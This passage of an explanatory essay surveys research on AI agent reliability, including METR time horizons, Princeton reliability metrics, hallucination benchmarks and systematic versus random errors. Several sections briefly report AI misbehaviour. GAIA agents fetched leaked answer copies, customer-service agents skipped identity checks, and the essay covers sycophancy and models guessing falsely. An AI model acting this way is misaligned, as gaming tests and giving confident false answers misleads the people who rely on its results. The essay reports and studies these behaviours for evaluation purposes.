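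Some evidence suggests that the slope holds steady. Ord notes that in METR's original data, the 80% horizon doubled every 213 days and the 50% horizon every 212. METR cites this similarity as its reason for expecting horizons at higher success rates to grow in a similar way. The shared slope's good performance also supports this, and Nguyen and Fithian confirmed that performance in their own analysis, where one slope for all models beat separate slopes on 11 of 12 measures of predictive accuracy.

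This evidence is weaker than it looks, though. METR warns that its 80% and 50% horizons are not independent estimates, because both come from the same two-parameter curve. Better results on very hard tasks can even lower a model's 80% horizon by making the curve shallower. The two horizons also haven't always grown at the same rate. Between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Opus 4.6, the 50% horizon rose from 59 minutes to 12 hours, a factor of 12, while the 80% horizon rose from 15 minutes to 70, a factor of less than 5. METR changed its tasks in between, and a few failures on easy tasks may explain much of the shallow curve for Opus 4.6, but those failures are real, and a buyer who needs 80% success got the smaller improvement.

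A floor under the failure rate would weaken the argument more. If a small share of attempts fails however short the task is, perhaps because the model misreads an instruction, lengthening the horizon doesn't reduce those failures. METR's fit with a 99.5% ceiling on success includes such a floor, so under it no model has a 99.9% horizon, however long its 50% horizon is. Success on the one-hour task would reach 99.1% in the third year instead of 99.6%, and would then level off just below 99.5%.

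METR loosely based its 99.5% ceiling on research suggesting that people fail trivial tasks between once in 100 and once in 200 attempts. The curve with the ceiling predicted held-out results about as well as the standard curve, so METR's data are consistent with a floor on the failure rate or with none. If there is a floor, it might fall with each new model. The fixed-slope argument would then hold only if the floor falls as fast as the rest of the failure rate. METR's 80% trend is no evidence for that, because a floor of half a percent barely affects an 80% horizon.

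### Errors that compound and errors that agents repair

The constant-hazard model has an intuitive explanation. If a task has many steps and any mistake causes it to fail, the chance of completing it is the product of the chances of getting each step right, as it was for the kitting robot's picks. An agent that gets 99% of steps right has about a 50% chance of completing 69 steps without a mistake, since 0.99⁶⁹ is about 0.5. To complete the same 69 steps 99% of the time, it could average only one mistake in about 6,900 steps.

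*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun et al., 2025) draws an optimistic conclusion from this arithmetic. Raising step accuracy from 99% to 99.5% doubles the number of steps an agent can complete at any given success rate, though the gain looks trivial on a benchmark of short questions. If the step error halves at regular intervals, the horizon therefore grows exponentially, even while scores on short tasks seem to have stalled.

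The assumption that any mistake is fatal is often wrong, because an agent that runs its code and sees an error message can try again. If it repairs nine out of ten mistakes, a 1% error rate per step becomes a 0.1% rate of fatal errors, and the 69 steps become about 690. Models have become better at recovering from mistakes. In a sample of failed runs reviewed for METR's original paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), more than a third of an early GPT-4 agent's failures came from repeating an action that had already failed, compared with 2 out of 32 for o1, a later OpenAI model. But an agent has to notice a mistake to repair it, and in the same study agents struggled to tell whether their work was correct when they had no tests or other clear feedback.

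The error rate also changes from step to step. Sinha and colleagues gave models a list of words, each paired with a number, then named one word per turn and asked for the running total. The task required no planning or outside knowledge. Nearly all the models got the first turn right almost every time, but the accuracy of even the best model tested this way, Qwen3-32B, fell below 50% within 15 turns. To find out why, the researchers edited the record of earlier turns to contain a chosen share of wrong answers. Models made more errors when their history contained more errors. Larger models were no less prone to this, but models trained to reason at length before answering were not affected. In a related test of how many steps a model could carry out in a single turn, GPT-5 completed more than 2,100, and the next best model, Claude 4 Sonnet, completed 432.

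Reasoning has not removed every such effect. In *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, Zhao (2026) had the small reasoning model Qwen3-8B work through chains of simple arithmetic in which each result feeds into the next. The 24-step chains were the first halves of the 48-step ones. In the first experiment, the model got all of the first 24 steps right in 697 of 800 runs when the chain ended there, but in only 573 of 800 when it continued to step 48. In a later experiment, Zhao traced most of this loss to the longer lists of numbers in the prompt, which added only 144 tokens (word fragments). With a second small model and chains of 48 and 96 steps, the gap was 32 percentage points.

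When Zhao restarted Qwen3-8B at step 25 with the correct intermediate value, its error rate fell to about the short-chain level. Splitting a long job at checkpoints may therefore make it considerably more reliable, if someone can verify the intermediate results. Zhao tested only small models on artificial tasks without tools. *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026), a study of agents that make production decisions, also found that the hazard rises during a run, and it recommends planning for shorter tasks than a constant error rate per step would allow.

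This seems to contradict the Weibull fits, which Ord took to show that the hazard falls as a task goes on. Zhao shows that METR's success curves can't establish that. If half of all tasks had a half-life of 1 hour for some agent and the other half 100 hours, with a constant hazard in each task, the pooled success rate would be 75% on one-hour tasks and 52% on four-hour tasks. A single constant hazard that gave 75% at one hour would give about 31% at four. The pooled curve flattens, even though the hazard within each task stays constant, because nearly all the longer tasks the agent still completes are of the easier kind.

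Zhao proved that when METR's curve puts the 80% horizon at less than a quarter of the 50% horizon, as it does for Opus 4.6, the curve could result from hazards that fall, stay constant or rise within tasks. Repeated runs of the same task are more informative. Zhao reanalyzed METR's repeated runs and found no evidence of falling hazards and, for some frontier models, signs of rising ones. But that interpretation assumes that the start of a long task is as hard as a short task of the same length, which was false in the arithmetic experiments.

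### People on the same tasks

Judged by their success rates, the professionals METR hired were not very reliable either. Ord read off METR's original chart that they completed about half of the tasks lasting an hour and a half. With a constant hazard rate, their success rate would fall to 25% at 3 hours and 0.4% at 12 hours. (Ord gives 6.25% for 12 hours, but that is the figure for 6 hours.) Their actual success rate at 12 hours was above 20%. A Weibull fit gives a κ of about 0.37 for people and 0.6 for AI models, so a person with the same 50% horizon as a model would do better on very long tasks and worse on very short ones.

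Ord suggests that people may be better at going back to fix a part that failed. He also suggests that the human curve may be flatter because it pools people of different abilities, just as pooling easy and hard tasks flattens a curve. METR adds that the people it hired often failed for reasons unrelated to the task's difficulty.

Taken literally, a κ of 0.37 and a 50% horizon of an hour and a half would give these professionals a 99% horizon of about a twentieth of a second. Experienced engineers are dependable for longer than that, so the 19 seconds for Opus 4.6 should not be taken as a limit on the model either. Opus 4.6's 50% horizon was already about eight times as long as theirs. Testing whether it is also more consistent than a person would require a different experiment, in which the same engineer attempts many similar tasks, because METR's few human attempts at each task came from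 different people.

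## What happened when reliability was measured separately from accuracy

Researchers can measure an agent's reliability by giving it the same task several times, changing the conditions, and recording how it fails as well as how often. Rabanser and colleagues at Princeton University conducted the broadest study of this kind, testing 15 models released between March 2024 and May 2026. In the final version, published at the International Conference on Machine Learning in 2026, they concluded that agents had become much more accurate over those two years but only slightly more reliable.

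That conclusion holds up better for some kinds of reliability than for others, and part of the pattern comes from how the researchers built their overall score.

### Four dimensions and twelve metrics

The researchers surveyed safety standards in fields such as aviation, nuclear power and carmaking, and found that all of them shared four concerns. Consistency is whether a system behaves the same way under the same conditions. Robustness is whether its performance holds up when conditions change. Predictability is whether its stated confidence indicates when it is likely to fail. Safety, which the study defines narrowly, is how often a system breaks its operating rules and how much harm results. The researchers chose twelve metrics before running any experiments, so that the results couldn't influence the choice. Each metric runs from 0 to 1, and higher is better.

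| Dimension | Metric | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Outcome | Whether repeated runs of a task all succeed or all fail |
| | Action mix | Whether runs use the same kinds of action |
| | Action order | Whether runs take actions in the same order |
| | Resources | Whether runs use similar amounts of time and money |
| Robustness | Faults | Accuracy when tools return errors |
| | Environment | Accuracy when data formats and field names change |
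| | Prompts | Accuracy when the instructions are reworded |
| Predictability | Calibration | Match between stated confidence and success rate |
| | Discrimination | Whether successes get higher confidence than failures |
| | Brier score | Calibration and discrimination together |
| Safety | Compliance | Share of tasks with no broken rule |
| | Harm severity | How mild the violations are when they occur |

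The researchers measure outcome consistency on each task as (2*p* − 1)², where *p* is the share of runs that succeed. An agent that succeeds on all five runs scores 1, and so does one that fails on all five. Four successes out of five give (2 × 0.8 − 1)² = 0.36, and three out of five give 0.04. The agent's overall score is the average over all tasks.

Each robustness metric is accuracy under changed conditions divided by accuracy under normal conditions, capped at 1. If an agent completes 80% of tasks as originally worded and 72% after rewording, its prompt robustness is 72/80, or 0.9.

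To measure predictability, the researchers asked each agent after every task how confident it was that it had succeeded. Discrimination is the chance that a randomly chosen success had a higher confidence rating than a randomly chosen failure, so random ratings score 0.5. The Brier score is 1 minus the average of (*c* − *y*)², where *c* is the stated confidence and *y* is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure. If an agent is 90% confident of success on each of two tasks but completes only one, the squared errors are 0.01 and 0.81, their average is 0.41, and the score is 0.59.

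Overall reliability is the simple average of consistency, robustness and predictability, with predictability measured only by the Brier score. The team reports safety separately because a catastrophe in one task out of 100 would barely change an average.

### How the tests worked

The team tested the agents on two benchmarks. GAIA has 165 questions that require web browsing, file handling and multi-step reasoning. The team also used 26 of TauBench's 50 airline customer-service tasks, leaving out the rest because other researchers had found errors in them.

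Each agent attempted every task five times. For the robustness tests, GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, wrote five rewordings of each task in the style of real users, with typos, abbreviations and sentence fragments. The researchers also renamed data fields, changed date formats and simulated faults such as timeouts and server errors in 20% of tool calls. To measure safety, they had GPT-4o read the run records and look for rule violations, such as a wrong refund or a skipped identity check.

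The fault test was milder than the 20% fault rate suggests. In the published pseudocode, the software around each tool retries a faulty call up to three times before it passes an error to the agent. The first retry has a 30% chance of succeeding, the second 50% and the third 70%. Only about one fault in ten remains after all three, so the agent receives an error on roughly 2% of its calls.

For models that allow it, the researchers set temperature, the parameter that controls randomness in the choice of words, to zero. The remaining differences between runs came from sources such as rounding errors that vary with a server's load. The researchers warn that their results may overstate reliability when users need a higher temperature to get the best accuracy.

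### Findings by dimension

Princeton University's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, a public leaderboard, lists combined scores for the 15 agents. Their accuracy runs from 17% to 80%.

Outcome consistency ranged from 0.55 to 0.87 and improved little over the two years. Agents tended to use the same kinds of actions on each run but in a different order, which makes their work harder to audit.

Most agents scored above 0.9 for robustness to faults and to changed data formats, though the fault scores are weak evidence because few faults reached the agents. Agents were less robust to reworded instructions, with scores from 0.76 to 0.96. The losses from rewording were worse on GAIA, where a slightly different reading of a question can lead an agent to run a different web search. TauBench allows only a few valid actions, which limits the effect of a misreading.

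Calibration improved clearly in newer models, but discrimination mostly stagnated or got worse on GAIA. Newer models got better at estimating their overall success rate, but not at identifying the tasks they would fail. Discrimination improved somewhat on TauBench, but even there, keeping only a model's most confident answers was usually no better than keeping a random selection. Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.7 were modest exceptions.

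Compliance with rules also improved. The least accurate agent broke no rules in 67% of tasks, while the six most accurate agents broke none in 94% to 99%. Wrong charges and refunds were the most common violation on TauBench.

The final version added four models from 2026. All four were noticeably more accurate than earlier ones, but on GAIA, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 were no more reliable than their predecessors.

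Larger models generally did better on calibration, robustness and safety, but smaller models were often at least as consistent. The researchers suggest that larger models vary more because they have more ways to solve a task. The metric also counts consistent failure as consistency, which may be part of the explanation. The least accurate agent on the leaderboard completes only a sixth of its tasks but has the fifth-highest outcome consistency, 0.80.

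### How closely reliability follows accuracy

Overall reliability is 0.69 for the least accurate agent and between 0.84 and 0.87 for the four most accurate. Across all 15 agents, the correlation between accuracy and overall reliability is about 0.92. A buyer who picked the more accurate of two agents would usually also get the more reliable one by this score.

The Brier score accounts for about three quarters of that relationship, rising from 0.43 for the least accurate agent to between 0.80 and 0.84 for the top four. The average of consistency and robustness alone rises only from 0.82 to between 0.86 and 0.90.

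The Brier score depends on accuracy by construction. An agent that claimed 90% confidence on every task would score 0.32 if it completed 17% of them and 0.83 if it completed 80%, even though its confidence wouldn't help anyone tell which tasks it had completed. The leaderboard's most accurate agent, at 80%, scores 0.81, slightly below the 0.83 in this example. Its discrimination is 0.54, which is close to chance and tied for the lowest of the 15 agents.

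Outcome consistency depends on accuracy too. For an agent with accuracy *a*, it can't fall below (2*a* − 1)². That minimum is 0 at 50% accuracy, 0.36 at either 20% or 80%, and 0.96 at 99%. Very weak agents therefore benefit as much as strong ones, and the lowest outcome consistency on the leaderboard belongs to an agent with 50% accuracy. The robustness ratios are less tied to accuracy, but they can make a serious decline look small. If an agent's accuracy drops from 98% to 93%, its failure rate more than triples, but its ratio is still 0.95.

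The claim that reliability improved more slowly than accuracy also depends on the scale. Several robustness scores were already near 1 and had little room to rise, so it is fairer to compare how far scores fall short of perfect. On that scale, reliability still improves less than accuracy, but it improves substantially. Between the least and the most accurate agent, the shortfall in reliability roughly halves, from 0.31 to 0.15, while the failure rate falls by a factor of four, from 83% to 20%.

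Five runs per task give only a coarse picture. Outcome consistency on one task can only be 1, 0.36 or 0.04. An agent with an even chance of success on every run should score 0, but it averages 0.2 because some of its results agree by luck. An agent that succeeds 90% of the time on a task will pass all five runs 59% of the time, so five passes aren't enough to distinguish it from one that succeeds 99.9% of the time. On the 26 TauBench tasks, one failed run in an otherwise perfect record lowers outcome consistency by about 0.025, so small differences between the leading agents mean little.

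### Corrections and limits

Four readers pointed out a mistake in the preprint's formula for outcome consistency. With five runs per task, the formula overestimated variance by a quarter, so every task with mixed results got a negative score, which the code then set to 0. Four successes out of five therefore scored the same as three, and the metric was in effect the share of tasks on which all runs agreed. In their essay on the preprint, Rabanser and colleagues reported outcome consistency of 30% to 75%, which made agents look more erratic than they do on the corrected scale.

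The team had wanted to separate consistency from accuracy by dividing the variance by the largest value possible at each success rate. The corrected formula loses some of that separation because it divides by a fixed 0.25, so the minimum now varies with accuracy.

The team also found three ways for agents to obtain GAIA's answers. A file containing the correct answer was in a folder the agent could open, file paths revealed the benchmark's name, and copies of the answers were online. In many cases an agent had gone directly to one of those copies. The researchers closed all three routes and, in the same audit, fixed problems that had hindered agents, including a missing software component that made every task with an Excel file fail. Leaked answers raise accuracy and probably consistency, while a broken tool produces perfectly consistent failures, so the earlier GAIA scores could be too high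 or too low.

The limits the researchers list include the use of only two benchmarks, an AI judge for safety and a single scaffold per benchmark. (A scaffold is the software that connects a model to its tools and runs it step by step.) The choice of scaffold can change scores greatly. *Life After Benchmark Saturation* (Nadgir, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-5.4 on CORE-Bench, where agents reproduce the results of scientific papers from the original code. The model scored 51% with one scaffold and 95% with another.

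A reviewer on PREreview, a site for open reviews of preprints, objected to the equal weights in the overall score because a bank and a research assistant would care about different failures. The reviewer also asked whether correlated metrics count the same quality twice. On the leaderboard, the correlations between consistency, robustness and predictability are about 0.2 to 0.4, so double counting looks like a minor problem. The weighting matters more, because the Brier score's one-third share produces most of the overall score's link with accuracy.

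Rabanser and colleagues accept that their metrics do not measure reliability in the engineering sense. They argue that, for agents that may meet any website or instruction, nobody has yet agreed what counts as a failure, what the operational profile is or which conditions apply. They call their metrics a "working operationalization" to use until those matters are settled, so an overall score of 0.87 does not mean an 87% probability of any outcome.

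### Whether capable models become reliable automatically

The researchers anticipate the objection that measuring reliability separately is redundant. A model with 100% accuracy is perfectly consistent and can truthfully claim full confidence every time. According to this objection, reliability should follow without special attention if capability keeps growing.

They reply that this is true only at perfect accuracy. Current models are well short of that on realistic tasks, and researchers keep designing harder benchmarks, so the gap is likely to persist. Until it closes, two models with the same accuracy can differ greatly in reliability, like the steady and erratic agents that both scored 60%.

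The reply is convincing for agents at 60% or 80% accuracy. But a separate measure of consistency gradually becomes redundant as accuracy rises, well before it reaches 100%. At 99% accuracy, the chance of passing all five runs of a task, averaged over tasks, must be between 95% and 99%, however the failures are distributed. The argument about harder benchmarks also matters less to a company that wants one fixed job done, because accuracy on that job can approach 100% even while the same model fails new benchmarks.

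The reply is much stronger for robustness and harm. A benchmark score of 99% puts no limit on how far accuracy falls when users word their requests differently, or on how much damage the agent does in the remaining 1% of cases. It also doesn't show whether the agent warns of those failures.

In their essay, the researchers also write that overall reliability would reach 100% in about three years if it kept rising in a straight line. They doubt it will keep rising that way, because they expect each tenfold cut in unreliability to be as hard as the last. Going from 99% to 99.9%, for example, would take as much work as going from 90% to 99%. They give no data for this judgement.

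The optimistic argument from time horizons has the same form. In that argument, the odds of failure on a given task fall by a factor of about four each year, so each tenfold cut takes about 20 months. The optimists and the Princeton team could therefore agree that each extra nine of reliability takes the same amount of work but disagree about how long that work takes.

### Repeated runs on newer models

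When Nadgir and colleagues, who include several of the Princeton authors, ran five agents from GPT-5 to GPT-5.4 another five times each on CORE-Bench, the more accurate agents were also more consistent. That fits the objection, although five agents are a small sample. Their predictability was poor, however. The agents succeeded in 93% of runs but reported an average confidence of 32%. Their confidence fell when commands had returned errors, but those errors did not correlate with failure, and no agent's confidence distinguished its successes from its failures better than chance. On TauBench, the agents in the Princeton study had been severely overconfident, so good calibration on one kind of task may not carry over to another.

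In *APIFlow-Bench*, Wan, Nourian and colleagues (2026) ran 19 models five times on each of 467 tasks that involve calling web services. Each model completed 85% to 92% of the tasks at least once, but the share completed all five times ranged from 42% to 86%. The differences in average accuracy were therefore mostly differences in consistency. When a model can already do a task, improving its average accuracy largely means making it succeed more consistently.

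Wan and colleagues' results also conflict with the finding that smaller models are as consistent as larger ones. Two small OpenAI models lost 15 and 26 percentage points between their average success rate and their rate of passing all five runs, while the leading models lost 2 to 4. One reason for the disagreement may be that the five-run pass rate doesn't count consistent failure as consistency. Wan and colleagues also ran their models at a temperature of 1, which allows more variation than the Princeton settings.

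Models that do well on a single attempt usually do well on repeated ones. On the programming tasks in *OpenGameEval* (2026), the model rankings on these two measures have a correlation of 0.90. But success dropped by about 31 points when the requirement changed from one success in five attempts to five in five.

The clearest recent case of equal accuracy with unequal consistency involves two of the newest models. Vrdoljak, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *ExpertCrowd-SWE*, gave seven models 100 difficult software changes, five times each, with partial credit for incomplete work. The two leaders had average scores too close to separate statistically:

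| | Claude Opus 5.5 | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Average score | 67.3% | 63.7% |
| Tasks with full credit at least once | 47 | 36 |
| Tasks with full credit all five times | 9 | 15 |
| Average spread of scores within a task (standard deviation) | 13.6 points | 7.3 points |

Someone who can test several attempts and keep the best would do better with Opus 5.5, while someone who gets only one attempt might prefer Astra. The comparison may make Opus 5.5 look better than it is, because the researchers excluded and repeated 27 of its runs that had hit a limit on steps or output, and a user would probably count those as failures. A third model, Claude Fable 5.1, had the benchmark average that changed least between rounds of runs among the seven models, but its scores on individual tasks varied the most, and those changes cancelled out in the average.

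Other studies found similar variation in different kinds of work. *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (2026) tested an agent built on GPT-5 that operated ordinary computer programs. The agent completed about 78% of tasks at least once in ten attempts but only 36% on all ten. In *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (2026), the share of 50 repeated tasks with varying results ranged from 18% to 46%, depending on the agent. *Agents Are Systems, Not Models* (2026) found variation even in whether agents finished, with 42% of the combinations of task and agent set-up finishing on some runs but not on others.

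### Assisting a person and acting unattended

These shortcomings matter more when no one reviews an agent's work before it takes effect. Princeton University's *Response to Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026), a submission to a US government standards centre, distinguishes augmentation from automation. In augmentation, a person reviews the work first, as a programmer does with suggested code, whereas in automation the agent's output is the final action. According to the submission, an agent that succeeds on 90% of tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest may be a useful assistant but is unacceptable for automation.

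This helps explain how coding assistants spread so widely while they were still unreliable. A programmer loses some time to an inconsistent suggestion, and variety is even welcome in brainstorming. But a customer-service bot has nobody to catch its mistakes. Rabanser and colleagues cite an Air Canada chatbot that wrongly told a customer he could claim a bereavement discount after travelling. A Canadian tribunal held the airline responsible and ordered it to pay damages.

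Many companies would like an agent to handle the cases it is confident about and pass the others to a person. Whether that works depends on discrimination, which is how well the agent's confidence separates its successes from its failures. Suppose an agent with 90% accuracy receives 1,000 requests and hands over the 200 it is least confident about. With perfect discrimination, those 200 include all 100 failures, and the agent makes no mistakes on the other 800. If its confidence is unrelated to whether it is right, the person sees only about 20 of the failures, and the agent gets about 80 of the remaining 800 wrong, the same 10% as before. Discrimination scores on the Princeton leaderboard run from 0.54 to 0.75, on a scale where 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect.

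## Which kinds of failure shrink as models become more capable

An overall reliability score can rise as models become more accurate, even if some kinds of failure never become less common. So a law firm worried about invented court cases and a bank worried about customers who trick its chatbot need separate answers about whether the next model will help.

In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) introduced a way to test whether more capable models also do better on safety benchmarks. They collected the scores of 26 chat models on a dozen capability benchmarks and used principal component analysis to find the weighted sum of those scores that varied most between models. This sum captured about 71% of the variation and became each model's capability score. They then compared the capability scores with the models' safety scores using Spearman's correlation, which compares rankings.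 A correlation of 100% means that both scores put the models in the same order, 0% that the two orders are unrelated, and −100% that one order reverses the other.

| What the benchmark tests | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|
| Recognising everyday moral considerations (ETHICS) | 82% |
| Questions chosen because they fooled earlier models (ANLI) | 82% |
| Avoiding common misconceptions (TruthfulQA) | 81% |
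| Resisting three kinds of jailbreak (prompts that get around a model's refusals) | −28% to −43% |
| Not repeating the user's preferred answer (sycophancy) | −67% |

About half of the safety benchmarks in the study mostly tracked capability. The paper's title refers to the risk that developers will present ordinary capability gains as progress on safety. But a high correlation with capability is good news for someone who wants a dependable system, because the next model should do better without special effort. For comparison, scores on the math sections of the two main US college admission tests have a correlation of 81.5%.

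With only 26 models, a correlation between about −39% and 39% could easily be due to chance. Two of the three jailbreak results fall in that range, so they are better evidence that capability didn't help than that it hurt. The sycophancy correlation is outside that range, so it is less likely to be due to chance.

How closely calibration tracks accuracy depends on the metric. On a general-knowledge benchmark, the researchers found that the correlation between models' calibration and accuracy was 95.5% using the Brier score and 20.1% using a measure of calibration error alone. The Brier score adds a second term to the calibration error, and that term shrinks as accuracy approaches 100%. This is largely why the Princeton reliability score rose with accuracy.

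A correlation between rankings shows the direction of a trend but not its size. If each more capable model failed slightly less often than the last, the correlation would be 100% even if the failure rate fell only from 30% to 29%. The models are also more than two years old, and trends can reverse. *Inverse Scaling*, a collection of tasks on which larger models did worse, led to the discovery of several trends that later reversed. There is more of the newer evidence on false answers than on any other kind of failure.

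### Why models guess

A hallucination is a plausible but false statement from a language model. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) traces hallucinations to two stages of training.

In the first stage, a model learns the patterns in a huge collection of text. Some facts, such as the birthdays of obscure people, follow no pattern, so a model can't work them out if it hasn't learned them. The researchers proved a lower bound on the error rate for such facts. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear exactly once, then after this stage a model should give false answers to at least about 20% of birthday questions, even if the text contains no errors.

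In the second stage, developers could train the model to admit when it doesn't know. Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual grading discourages this. Most benchmarks give one point for a correct answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". Guessing therefore never scores worse than declining, and a model with a 30% chance of being right expects 0.3 points from guessing and 0 from declining. Training a model to do well on these benchmarks trains it to guess. Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know" and one gave partial credit.

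Their remedy is to subtract points for wrong answers and to state the penalty in the question. To make answering worthwhile only above a confidence of *t*, the penalty should be *t*/(1 − *t*) points. A model with confidence *c* then expects

*c* − (1 − *c*) × *t*/(1 − *t*)

points from answering, which is positive only when *c* is greater than *t*. A threshold of 50% needs a penalty of 1 point, 75% needs 3 and 90% needs 9. (The paper gives 2 for the 75% threshold, but its formula gives 3.) With a penalty of 9, a model that is 80% sure expects to lose a point by answering.

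Kalai and colleagues want mainstream benchmarks to adopt such penalties, because a separate hallucination test would have little effect while many other tests reward guessing. They add that giving a model a search engine helps, but these tests still reward guessing whenever the search finds nothing conclusive.

The argument is theoretical and doesn't show how many hallucinations come from grading, but it implies that a developer could sharply reduce false answers without giving the model more knowledge.

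### The most accurate models and the least prone to false answers

*AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) describes a benchmark from Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, that can be used to check this. The benchmark has 6,000 difficult factual questions in fields such as law, health and software. Models answer without tools and are told that declining is better than giving a wrong answer. The main score is the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of false ones. The company separately reports a hallucination rate, which is the share of false answers among all the questions the model answered falsely, answered only partly or declined.

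The table follows the most accurate model at four points over about a year. (GPT-5 shared first place with Grok 4, from Elon Musk's company xAI.)

| Most accurate model | Correct answers | False answers | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, November 2025 | 39% | 49% | 81% |
| Gemini 3 Pro, early 2026 | 54% | 40% | 88% |
| Claude Fable 5.1, September 2026 | 67% | 24% | 73% |
| Claude Fable 5.2, December 2026 | 79% | 12% | 57% |

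False answers fell by a factor of four, mostly because the models knew more. The share of questions they failed to answer correctly fell by a factor of 2.9, while the hallucination rate fell by a factor of only 1.4. The actual improvement is probably larger, because the December figures come from Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, a harder version that leaves out questions that had become too easy.

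GPT-5 gave more false answers than correct ones to these questions. About one in eight of Claude Fable 5.2's answers is false. But when Fable 5.2 lacks the right answer, it still gives a false one more than half the time.

The most accurate models are not the ones that hallucinate least. In December, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and Gemini 4 Argon shared the lowest hallucination rate, 4%, followed by LFM3-1.7B, a tiny model by current standards, at 8%. In September, the lowest rate was 1%, from a model with about a billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training). A small model can reach a rate this low by declining to answer nearly everything, which makes it safe but not very useful. Gemini 4 Argon shows that a frontier model can have a low rate too.

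The better choice between Fable 5.2 and Argon depends on how harmful a false answer is. AA-Omniscience subtracts one point for each false answer, and Fable 5.2 leads all models with a score of 67. If the penalty were nine points, which corresponds to a 90% confidence threshold, Fable 5.2 would score about −29, and Argon would beat it with any accuracy above about 5%. This comparison may be unfair to Fable 5.2, which might decline to answer more often if warned of the harsher penalty.

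Changes between successive versions of a model are the best evidence that how often a model guesses can change separately from how much it knows. Gemini 3.1 Pro's hallucination rate was 38 percentage points lower than Gemini 3 Pro's, according to The Decoder's *Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview tops Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index*. Greater knowledge can't explain that drop, because the newer model was about as accurate as the older one in Artificial Analysis' results, at 55% against 56%.

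Between Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and Fable 5.1, accuracy rose from 65.4% to 67.2%, but the hallucination rate also rose, from 63.6% to 72.6%. Fable 5.1 attempted 93.4% of the questions, and Artificial Analysis (2026) found that the extra correct and false answers cancelled out in the main score. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 costs well below Fable 5* similarly attributes Opus 5's 50% hallucination rate to answering more often when uncertain. Opus 5 led Artificial Analysis's overall capability index at the time.

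That index now gives developers some reason to discourage their models from guessing. According to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, accuracy on AA-Omniscience makes up 10% of the index and avoiding hallucinations another 5%. This is close to what Kalai and colleagues asked for, since a score that developers advertise now includes credit for declining to answer.

### Systematic and random errors

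Trying again may fix a mistake that a model makes only on some attempts, but not one that it makes on every attempt. In *The Hot Mess of AI*, Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) measured how much of models' error is of each kind by running each question at least 30 times.

Their method is easiest to follow for a coding test that a model passes with probability *p*. The error rate, 1 − *p*, splits into two parts:

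1 − *p* = (1 − *p*)² + *p*(1 − *p*)

The first part is systematic error, which statisticians call squared bias, and the second is random error, or variance. The researchers add up both parts over all tasks and call the random share of the total "error-incoherence". This share is 0% for the steady agent that always solves the same 60 tasks out of 100, and 60% for the erratic agent that has a 60% chance of solving each task.

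The random share of error can rise even as random errors become rarer, so a higher share doesn't mean that a model has become more erratic. Suppose the erratic agent's success rate rises from 60% to 90% on every task. Its error falls from 40 points to 10, and the random part falls from 24 points to 9, so the random share rises from 60% to 90%.

Hägele and colleagues tested how size affects errors in Qwen3, a family of open models with up to 32 billion parameters. Larger models made fewer errors on questions of every difficulty. On easy questions, the random share of the remaining error also fell. On the hardest questions, systematic error shrank faster than random error, so the random share stayed level or rose, though this trend was noisy. The team found a similar pattern in small models trained from scratch to imitate a simple optimisation procedure, which moves step by step towards the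 lowest point of a mathematical function. As these models grew, their ability to move towards the right point improved faster than their ability to follow a long path to it consistently.

The link with reasoning length was clearer. In every frontier model the team tested, the random share rose with the length of reasoning or the number of actions, on science questions, coding and safety questions. Difficulty could explain this, since models reason longer about harder problems. To check, the researchers divided the attempts at each question into a shorter and a longer half. The two halves were about equally accurate, but errors in the longer half were considerably more random. However, giving a model a larger budget for reasoning slightly reduced the random share in most models, so long reasoning may be a sign that an attempt is going badly rather than the cause.

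Random errors are easier to remove than systematic ones. When the researchers averaged several answers from o4-mini, an OpenAI model, systematic error didn't change, but random error fell in inverse proportion to the number of answers, so averaging ten would remove 90% of it. Averaging works for answers to questions, but not for actions an agent can't undo, such as sending a payment.

The study covers models from 2025, such as Claude Sonnet 4, on tasks with clear right answers. Even so, its results suggest that better models will make fewer random errors, but that random errors will make up a growing share of the remaining failures on hard, long tasks.

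### Easy questions

*Larger and More Instructable Language Models Become Less Reliable*, published by Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues in *Nature* in 2024, found that across several model families, larger models trained with more human feedback were more accurate overall but declined fewer questions. They gave plausible but wrong answers to many questions that smaller models would have avoided. Questions that people found easy were usually easier for the models too, but even at the lowest difficulty, users could not trust every answer. Schellaert told AlphaGalileo, in *Large artificial intelligence language models, increasingly unreliable*, that people supervising models rely on them too heavily to catch their errors.

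The Gemini 4 models show that scaling up no longer has to make models less likely to decline questions, although Claude Fable 5.1 still attempted nearly every question it was asked. Failures on easy questions have been more persistent. Zhou and colleagues collected examples from newer models such as o1-preview and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but these were anecdotal and gave no failure rate. METR's data are firmer evidence that Claude Opus 4.6, a strong model from early 2026, still sometimes failed tasks that take people only a few minutes. Such failures were rarer in larger Qwen3 models but did not disappear.

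### Failures that depend on what training rewards

Capability growth most reduces failures that come from missing knowledge or skill. It also reduces random errors, though more slowly on hard tasks. Among the models Ren and colleagues tested in 2024, the more capable ones were not more resistant to jailbreaks and were more sycophantic. In the Princeton results, newer models were better calibrated, but their confidence mostly did not distinguish right answers from wrong ones any better.

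Many of the remaining failures depend on what developers reward. Guessing is the best-documented example, and agents seem to do something similar when their instructions are incomplete. *AI's Reliability Gap*, arachnemag's essay on recent benchmarks, describes a benchmark that withholds information an agent needs and lets it ask a simulated user. With complete instructions, the first models tested solved 75% to 89% of tasks at least once in three attempts. When they had to notice that information was missing and ask for it, they solved 4% to 24%, and the best score has since risen only to about 29%.

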